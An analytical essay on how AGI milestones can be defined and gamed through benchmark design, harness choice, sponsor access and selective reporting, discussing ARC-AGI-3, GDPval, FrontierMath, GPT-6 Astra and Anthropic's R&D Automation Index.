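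A lower threshold is much safer. If 12% of the answer key is wrong, a good solver can still comfortably reach 70%, though this is slightly harder than it appears. On a 1,000-question test, the solver must get 700 of the 880 sound questions right, or about 80%. Whoever writes a milestone should find out the test's error rate before choosing a threshold. If nobody has audited a new test, they should assume an error rate of at least 10%, judging by these four tests.

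### Corrections after release

Correcting a test's errors creates a new problem, because the result is a different test. ARC-AGI-3's reported scores changed within weeks of its launch, even though no fault had been found in its games. The first version of ARC Prize's paper, from March 2026, gave 0.37% as the best score, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision gave 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with the Google model second at 0.40%.

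Differences this small have no practical importance, but the same kind of change could determine whether a system reaches a milestone. Under ARC-AGI-3's formula, a system that uses 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. If ARC Prize recalculated the baseline as 12, the same play would get 36%. A milestone defined only as "50% on ARC-AGI-3" does not specify which baseline applies.

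The definition therefore has to include the test's version number. When a test's owners find errors, they can rerun the earlier systems and publish the results on both versions, so readers can see how much of a later gain comes from the corrections. Rerunning the systems costs money, and it is best done promptly because companies sometimes withdraw old models.

The makers also have to decide how much to release. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and use different mechanics. ARC Prize changed the balance because a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, check its own solutions and train on them. The private puzzles will then be largely familiar to the model, even if nobody has leaked them. ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two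 tests, whether or not anyone intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. The run shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much this raised its score.

### Do new tests move the goalposts?

In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet had designed to measure intelligence, and he called the result a genuine breakthrough. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later, and ARC-AGI-3 a year after that. Passing may seem to lead only to a new test if someone takes the name "ARC-AGI" literally.

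*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) says that o3's score was either evidence of intelligence or a sign that the test measured intelligence poorly and the field needed other tests. It then outlines a new benchmark. Critics may be right to reject the test, but if they reject every test on which an AI scores well, no result could change their minds.

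ARC Prize replies that each test measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as AI improves and the gap changes. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize warned that saturating it would not prove AGI. Phan and colleagues said much the same about a high score on Humanity's Last Exam.

ARC Prize had preview games for ARC-AGI-3 ready in July 2025, when no system was close to passing ARC-AGI-2, so it did not create the third test to avoid accepting a result on the second. It also kept the same standard for ARC-AGI-3 once a system came close to meeting it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper says that a system beats the test by matching human efficiency on games it has never seen, and when GPT-6 Astra did so in one of its two harnesses, ARC Prize said that it had met the standard.

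The reply is weaker on what the scores mean. The same paper says the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close AI is to human-level general intelligence. If 0.5% in March was evidence that AI was far from that level, then 99.9% in September has to count as evidence that it is closer by a similar amount, and not only as evidence of progress at games.

ARC-AGI tasks, described as "easy for humans", have also become less easy: people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Very few people can do either. A test of these abilities might be useful, but it would no longer measure a gap between AI and an ordinary person.

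The residual gap is a good guide for research because it shows what systems still cannot do, but it is no use as a milestone because there is no rule for when to stop. Designers can keep making new tests as long as they can find something that people do better, and how long that lasts depends partly on how clever the designers are. People writing a contract or a forecast can still use one test from the series if they fix the version and the threshold and disregard later versions. The accusation of moving the goalposts is fair when somebody says in advance that a certain score would count as AGI, then withdraws this after a system reaches it. ARC Prize never made that promise, so a high score on any of its tests has never been enough to establish that AGI has arrived.

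## Who writes the test, and when

A test's author can determine much of the result through the choice of tasks, even if every answer is marked correctly. Suppose a developer wants to show that its system can do office work. Of 1,000 typical tasks, 600 come with complete instructions and 400 require asking colleagues what they want. The system can do 480 of the first group and 120 of the second, or 600 in total.

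1. The developer tests only the tasks with complete instructions, because colleagues are hard to simulate. The score rises from 60% to 80%.
2. It drops 120 tasks on which its graders disagreed. The system had failed 90 of them, so the score rises to 94%.
3. It compares the system with recent graduates, who score 88%, although experienced staff score 96%.
4. It announces that 90% counts as professional level.

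Each of the four steps has a respectable reason, which the developer may sincerely believe. Anyone who checks the remaining 480 answers will find no errors.

A developer can also have an interest in making a test harder to pass. Even one that wants to pass an AGI test may prefer to stay below the danger thresholds in its own safety policy, since crossing one commits it to expensive precautions. It could then keep the tasks that involve colleagues, compare the system with its best engineers and set the pass mark at 97%. A critic who has long called AI overrated would find those choices just as natural.

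### OpenAI's test of paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and OpenAI later published a test of such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and selects the mainly digital occupations in each that earn the most in total. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance, were digital.

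Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed them. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a human professional and said which was better.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, and GPT-5 scored nearly three times that.

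OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result in which a competitor came first. The result is good evidence that nobody slanted the test towards OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence that the test isn't slanted towards what language models in general do well. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work, tasks that involve communicating with other people, and tasks that depend on proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each prompt supplies the full context, and in their own experiment the model did worse when it was given less. They acknowledge these limits and plan to relax them. For now, the test resembles the 600 tasks with complete instructions more than the whole thousand.

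Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all American wages. So if "most" refers to wages, even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system meets the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work."

OpenAI has not set a GDPval score that would count as AGI, and the obvious choice, 50%, has drawbacks. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. If graders called a tenth of the pairs ties, it would score 55%. A model could also average 60% while losing to the professionals in most occupations, by scoring 90% in 20 occupations and 35% in the other 24. Two experts agreed about the same comparison only 71% of the time, and graders could sometimes guess which company's model they were reading, for example when Grok referred to itself by name, as it occasionally did.

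OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026), though one would have been natural to publish when the company's president was talking of an "AGI era". The results table OpenAI published with the model has dozens of rows, including internal tests of design, data science and database migration that no outsider can check.

This omission proves very little about Astra. OpenAI's table includes some tests on which Astra trails, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have been deterred by the time grading takes. Patwardhan and colleagues used nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model on 220 tasks could take about 2,000 hours of experts' time. But a company that writes a test close to its own definition of AGI shouldn't be able to choose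 which models' scores to report if the test is to serve as a public standard. OpenAI could fix this by promising to publish a GDPval score for every flagship model, whatever the result.

### A sponsor with the answers

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI was paying for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed the partnership only around then. Early in 2025, after complaints, Epoch AI explained who owned the problems and who could see the answers.

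The terms, as given in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, were these:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it may not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
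- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Nothing stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, yet many of them did not know.

OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told critics that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to disclose the partnership.

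Branford and Kraft (2026) seem to overstate the problem in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". No one has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, and keeping it would have limited the company's advantage. Suppose OpenAI had ten equally good versions of o3, each able to solve 25% of such problems, and used the 300 problems to pick one. If chance affected each version's score independently, the highest would be about 29%. This is a real advantage over a rival, but far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%. OpenAI could also have studied the problems to decide which branches of mathematics to train on, and nobody outside the company can estimate how much that would have helped.

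Epoch AI's remedy was the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had kept a separate set private all along, but Epoch AI wrote in its own post that it was still finalising the set, so the check was apparently not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. The check is also weak, because a model that scored 25% on the 250 problems OpenAI could see in full would have to score about 12% or lower on the other 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap.

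Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public proactively. These are good rules, but they don't change OpenAI's existing access. Epoch AI's later FrontierMath Erdős benchmark avoids the difficulty more thoroughly because its problems are unsolved, so there are no solutions for a sponsor to see. A sponsor could still influence which problems are included.

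### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3 by doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26% of its research was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. It found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

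Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Using somebody else's scale was a sensible safeguard because it kept Anthropic from drawing the lines between levels to suit itself. But the rater still has to decide what counts as "most" of a task or a "high-level" prompt, and at least 64% of the research is rated one level below AL4. If the rater were slightly generous and moved a tenth of that work up to AL4, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. Anthropic could measure this error with little effort by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

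It is hard to say whether Anthropic would prefer a higher or lower number. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that the company was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors tend to like fast progress. But Anthropic also wrote its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and staying below those thresholds is more convenient for the company.

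Anthropic's case that its models are below the threshold has rested on thin evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined that case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They probably know the most about what the model can do, but they work for the company that the result affects.

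Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

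In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic now seems to have crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

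METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Evidence this uncertain should not be enough to claim that a system has passed an AGI threshold or that it is safely under a danger threshold, because in both cases the developer making the claim has to prove it. A milestone definition should therefore specify who has to prove what. Otherwise a developer can present the same uncertain result as a pass in a press release and as reassurance in a risk report.

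### What safeguards can and cannot do

When a test's author has a stake in the result, the obvious remedy is to find an author who has none. METR comes close, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR still published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic, but this dependence limited what it could show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

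Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold them, and it would apply to almost any independent test of research automation.

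A company with a stake in the result can also write a hard test. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have learned about old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version of the hacking benchmark ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Both scores may have fallen only because the new vulnerabilities are harder to exploit. OpenAI could also benefit from a low score on a dangerous skill, but it still placed Astra at Critical, a level in its safety framework that requires stronger safeguards.

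When nobody disinterested is available to write a test, its author can at least disclose who paid for it, who owns the questions and who has seen them. Epoch AI's disclosures let readers treat o3's score with more caution, but readers still could not know how many points to subtract. Disclosure also depends on the goodwill of those who hold the information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on AI research automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

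Random selection keeps an author from picking convenient items. The author first publishes a list of everything in the domain, then draws the items using random numbers from a public source. Suppose the list has 10,000 tasks and a system can do 60% of them. An author choosing by hand could easily find 200 that the system passes. If the 200 were drawn at random, the system would score between 53% and 67% about 95% of the time and would have a negligible chance of reaching 90%.

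Whoever writes the list of tasks a benchmark draws on decides what is on it, and so can slant it. A list from a third party is better, and GDPval used the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks. But to turn an entry such as "prepare a financial report" into a test item, someone has to invent the company, the figures and the deadline, and one writer's version may be much easier than another's. GDPval's experts wrote tasks from their own experience and then classified them against the database, so their set is broad but not a random sample.

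A test's author has to set the passing threshold before anyone knows the results, even privately, so that no one can choose it to suit them. Otherwise, a developer that has seen a score of 84% in an internal run can announce a threshold of 80% and appear to be taking a risk. Setting a threshold early also locks in any mistake, such as demanding 90% on a test with a faulty answer key. A vague threshold commits people to little even if it stays fixed for years, as the disagreement over "dramatic acceleration" illustrates.

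### Sealing a test in advance

A hash function makes it possible to check some of these promises even while the test is secret. It is a program that turns any file into a short code that serves as its fingerprint.

1. The author puts the items, the answer key, the marking rules, the harness settings and the threshold into one file, and adds a long string of random characters. Without that string, someone who guessed the contents of the file could confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint.
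2. The author runs the file through the hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to construct a second file that matches.
3. The author publishes the fingerprint somewhere that fixes the date and that the author cannot edit, such as a newspaper.
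4. The developer finishes the system, and evaluators run the test on it.
5. The author releases the file. Anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

If the fingerprints match, the author has not changed a question, an answer or the threshold since publication. This protects the public from an author who might alter the test, and it lets the author rebut a developer who complains that the test changed after the system did well.

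A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the test is good or that the author kept it secret from the developer. The author can also cheat by sealing many tests and opening only one whose result suits them. If a system has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 sealed tests, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A public register can prevent this if authors must list every sealed test and open them all by a set date.

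Opening the file also uses up the items, since developers can then train on them. The author can save most of them by fingerprinting each item separately, with its own random string, and publishing all the fingerprints. Auditors then pick 50 items at random for the author to open, and the rest stay sealed for the next system. If one item in ten is faulty, a random 50 will include at least one faulty item more than 99% of the time, though the auditors still have to recognise it.

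### Milestones defined by a rule for making tests

Another way to stop people from preparing for specific questions is to specify a procedure for writing the test instead of a fixed list. Several definitions of AGI do this, so the questions do not exist until somebody carries out the procedure.

In Turing's imitation game, the oldest of these tests, the judge may ask anything, so a developer cannot collect the questions in advance. But no two judges run the same test, and a machine's result depends on how good the judge is.

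The forecaster Matthew Barnett tried to set a standard for the judging in his Metaculus question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The conversation lasts at least two hours, the judges and the human participants are experts in how AI systems fail, and all of them try to expose the machine. It passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

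That passing mark depends heavily on the number of human participants, which the rule doesn't specify. With five, the machine passes if half the judges prefer it to at least one of them. About one judge in six would rank a machine that nobody could tell from a person last, so it would pass comfortably, and a noticeably worse machine might pass too. With only one human participant, even the indistinguishable machine would need at least half the judges to prefer it to that person, and it could fail by chance up to half the time.

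*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", which lets the judge choose what to test, as Turing's did, but replaces conversation with work. Ng objects to fixed, published test sets because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. In his test, the judge designs a work experience lasting several days, which the candidate does not see beforehand. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a browser and video calls. It might, for example, train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

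Ng's test seems closer than any fixed benchmark to what most people would expect of AGI. It also covers skills that GDPval leaves out, such as talking to people and learning on the job. But Ng does not specify how many jobs a machine has to do. A machine that can do 70% of the jobs judges might choose has a 34% chance of passing three in a row and a 3% chance of passing ten. Ten sessions of several days each, with professionals doing the same work for comparison, would be expensive, and nobody could repeat them exactly for next year's model. Ng also says openly that it would be good if every current system failed, because that would deflate the hype.

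In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a "living benchmark". They argue that nobody can list every task a general system should be able to do, so the benchmark needs a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new ones. This keeps the test up to date, but a system could meet the standard one year and fall short the next without having changed. Someone would also have to decide which tasks to add, and AI developers would presumably want to take part.

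Metaculus once proposed an annual event to test the most general systems available on tasks that changed every year and that developers did not know in advance. It wanted to measure what François Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. The event would score systems by degree of generality rather than pass or fail them, so using it to define a milestone would require a threshold. Because the tasks would change, a fixed threshold would be harder to reach in some years than in others.

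One reader objected on different grounds, suggesting with weak confidence that developers would compete to raise a well-publicised number and that AI would advance faster as a result. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it would not go ahead without carefully considering the consequences.

Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion does not depend on a single test event, and a developer cannot prepare for it by studying a particular test, because one overlooked weakness is enough to fail. It also gives ARC Prize's series of tests a stopping point, which the series otherwise lacks.

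Nobody can observe the absence of such a task. A failed search may mean that none exists or that people gave up too soon. A system might also fail for decades because of a trivial quirk, such as being fooled by a kind of picture that fools no human.

To make the criterion usable, someone would have to limit the search. They might give 100 designers six months and offer a prize for any task that at least eight out of ten untrained people can do and the system cannot. If nobody claimed the prize, the milestone would count as reached. The result would depend on who the designers were and how big the prize was, so a developer who wanted to announce AGI would have an incentive to keep the prize small.

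## Who runs the test and decides that it was passed

A sound test can produce a misleading pass even when its author has no stake in the result. The people who run the test choose the software around the model, the time limit and the number of attempts, and the people who report the results choose which ones to publish. Someone then has to decide whether the published result amounts to the milestone. All of these problems arose within a few hours of the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

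### One model in two harnesses

Live Science reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman suggested people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. OpenAI did use those materials to highlight a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions.

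On the same day, ARC Prize published that score alongside the 62.7% from its Standard harness. It also gave results for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
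| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

In the Standard harness, a higher effort setting raised Astra's score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer moves. The setting hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when effort was set to "none". So extra thinking could not make up for the lack of the adapter.

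In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8% mostly to lost memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

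OpenAI instead kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which condenses the model's long history into a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. The Provider Adapter that ARC Prize used for Astra keeps the same two kinds of information.

The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes scores from the two harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated it. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in less than two months, so the harness does not fully explain Astra's result.

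### Which harness is fairer

OpenAI has a good argument for the richer harness. The company trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve that reasoning, so a test that removes it measures a system that few customers use. The human testers also remembered what they had just tried, so if a milestone compares a machine with people, erasing the machine's memory after every move puts only the machine at a disadvantage.

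EconoTimes reports that ARC Prize's most striking comparison with people comes from runs with the adapter, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Live Science reports that Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. A comparison using only the Standard harness would have shown little about whether Astra learns as efficiently as someone with an ordinary memory.

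The case for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same simple interface, so a company cannot raise its score by building better software around the model. The adapter also preserves reasoning in an opaque form, so an outsider cannot read what Astra carries from one move to the next. ARC Prize can count the moves and check the result, but it cannot check how much each part of the system contributed.

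Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both may be right, since a programmer can use those features with OpenAI's models but presumably not with a model from Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI had an interest in the argument. It looked for faults in the harness after its models had scored badly, and published its findings five weeks before launching Astra. The findings may still be right, but developers with such an interest are likely to find the faults that lower their scores and leave the others alone, just as an audit of failed questions misses the questions that are passed too easily.

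A harness can also add more than memory. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without Nvidia's harness and completed every level with it. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, describes another harness in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness writes the current board to a text file and keeps a log of the game, which Opus 5 can search and analyse with short programs. Both results are the builders' own, and if they used the public games, comparing these results with a score on the hidden games exaggerates the gain.

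Keeping the model's own thoughts restores something the human testers had, but letting it write programs gives it a tool they presumably lacked. That could be quite reasonable for a milestone about office work, where people use computers too, but it changes the claim for one about learning an unfamiliar game. TNW observes that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Anyone announcing the result carefully would say that Astra passed *with the adapter*.

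The lower score, 62.7%, is also better than it looks. Astra earned it on hidden games, in the harness that OpenAI considers unfair. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the benchmark's efficiency formula. The comparison is rough because the games differ and OpenAI, which produced the human estimate, has an interest in the result. Still, Astra's score does not clearly fall short of an ordinary person's.

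ARC Prize now publishes both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each with its harness. This is the right policy for a leaderboard, but anyone defining a milestone has to choose which result counts.

ARC Prize did not treat the higher score as proof of AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch post that Astra had in effect matched people on the benchmark, but he wrote on ARC Prize's site that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Co-founder Mike Knoop said they lacked the evidence to claim that. On launch day, Gary Marcus likewise wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust Astra's new ability would turn out to be.

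### When the published numbers move

The ARC-AGI-3 score came with a table from an outside operator, but many of the other numbers in OpenAI's launch post came from OpenAI alone, and some of them changed during the day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post.

| Result | First version | Later that afternoon | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
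| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout. Its lead over Fable 5.1 was about 10 points in the first version, 20 in the second and 15 the next day, although neither model had changed. On a test with 41 private problems, these leads correspond to Fable solving 36, then 32, then 34.

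OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate. The revisions do not look like simple cheating, since they raised Sol's hacking score, which made Astra's advance look smaller, and also raised two Anthropic scores on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal because the test setup is often still changing in the last days before a launch.

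Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score, rather than training for it. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

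OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists and as 99.9% or slightly more in the published post. Both are ARC Prize's figures for the adapter, the first at max effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI says in the post that it reports the maximum score at any effort, so it probably switched to the higher one. The difference hardly matters at 99%, but the reporting rule does, because a company that tries five settings and reports the best result gets five chances to cross a threshold.

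### Choosing the conditions

An older case shows that a weak system can be declared to have passed a test when the conditions favour it. In June 2014, researchers from the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, that it was human.

Eugene Goostman's programmers presented the chatbot as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in a foreign language. When its replies missed the point of a question or showed no knowledge of a subject, judges could attribute this to the boy's age or his English. The judges also had only five minutes for each pair of conversations, which left little time to follow up on evasive answers.

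The organisers' pass mark of 30% comes from Turing's 1950 prediction that, in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Turing was predicting how well machines would do, and he did not say that fooling three judges in ten would show that a machine could think. A machine indistinguishable from a human would fool half the judges, well above the pass mark.

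With so few judges, luck mattered as well. Even if Goostman fooled only a quarter of judges in the long run, it would fool at least 10 out of 30 about one time in five. It had already come close at a similar event in 2012, with 29%. A program that enters enough of these events will probably pass one eventually. The Reading organisers broke none of their own conditions, since they could cite Turing for the five minutes and the 30%, and no rule forbade the persona, but those conditions were too weak to support the claim.

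Conditions can favour some competitors even when the test is the same for everyone. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

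If all 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above that variant's true level. In practice some variants were surely better than others, and a company is entitled to release its best one. Measuring the chosen variant again with new votes would correct the inflated score, because the new score would reflect the variant's ability without the luck that helped it get chosen.

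The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed much of the paper and said that any developer could submit models for testing before release. Several of its authors had an interest of their own, since they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Others were also unhappy with Meta. The version of Llama 4 that ranked so high was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version released to the public did much worse. Meta denied boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

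### Choosing the results

A developer can also mislead people by running many tests properly and announcing only the ones its system passes. If a system lacks the ability in question but has a 10% chance of passing any given test by a fluke, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

1. The chance of failing any one test is 0.9.
2. The chance of failing all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35.
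3. The chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.35, or about 65%.

So the developer will probably have a pass to announce, and a reader who sees only that pass will think it had a 10% chance of happening by luck. Real tests are not fully independent, because a system that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on another. This lowers the chance of at least one lucky pass below 65%, but not to 10% unless the tests are practically identical.

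Requiring a system to pass a second time on new items makes a lucky pass much less likely. The chance of a fluke on any one test is then 1%, and the chance of at least one fluke across the ten tests falls to just under 10%. Publishing all ten results is cheaper and works nearly as well, because readers can see that one pass in ten is what luck would produce.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, shows why a developer should choose in advance which results to report. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi lists the tests in OpenAI's benchmark graphs, which mostly cover professional work, coding and science. ARC-AGI-3 is not among them, though it had been central to the September launch. The omission may be innocent, since a model cannot visibly improve on a score of 99.9%. But the score on the Standard harness could still have risen by 37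 points, and reporting it would have helped to show whether the ability that Marcus asked about was robust.

The comparisons OpenAI did publish also need care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model had replaced it. Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine than on the rest to close the gap, so the exclusion probably does not affect which model scored higher. OpenAI also reported a gain of 6.2 points over the previous Astra on the follow-up to GDPval, its test of paid work, but that follow-up is internal, so no outsider can repeat it.

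By the end of November, the claim that Astra marked the arrival of AGI had gained little support. EconoTimes still described the broader claim as unverified on 28 October. thezvi found the successor extremely good at hard problems but surprisingly bad at working out what its user wanted, which most people would not expect of a general intelligence.
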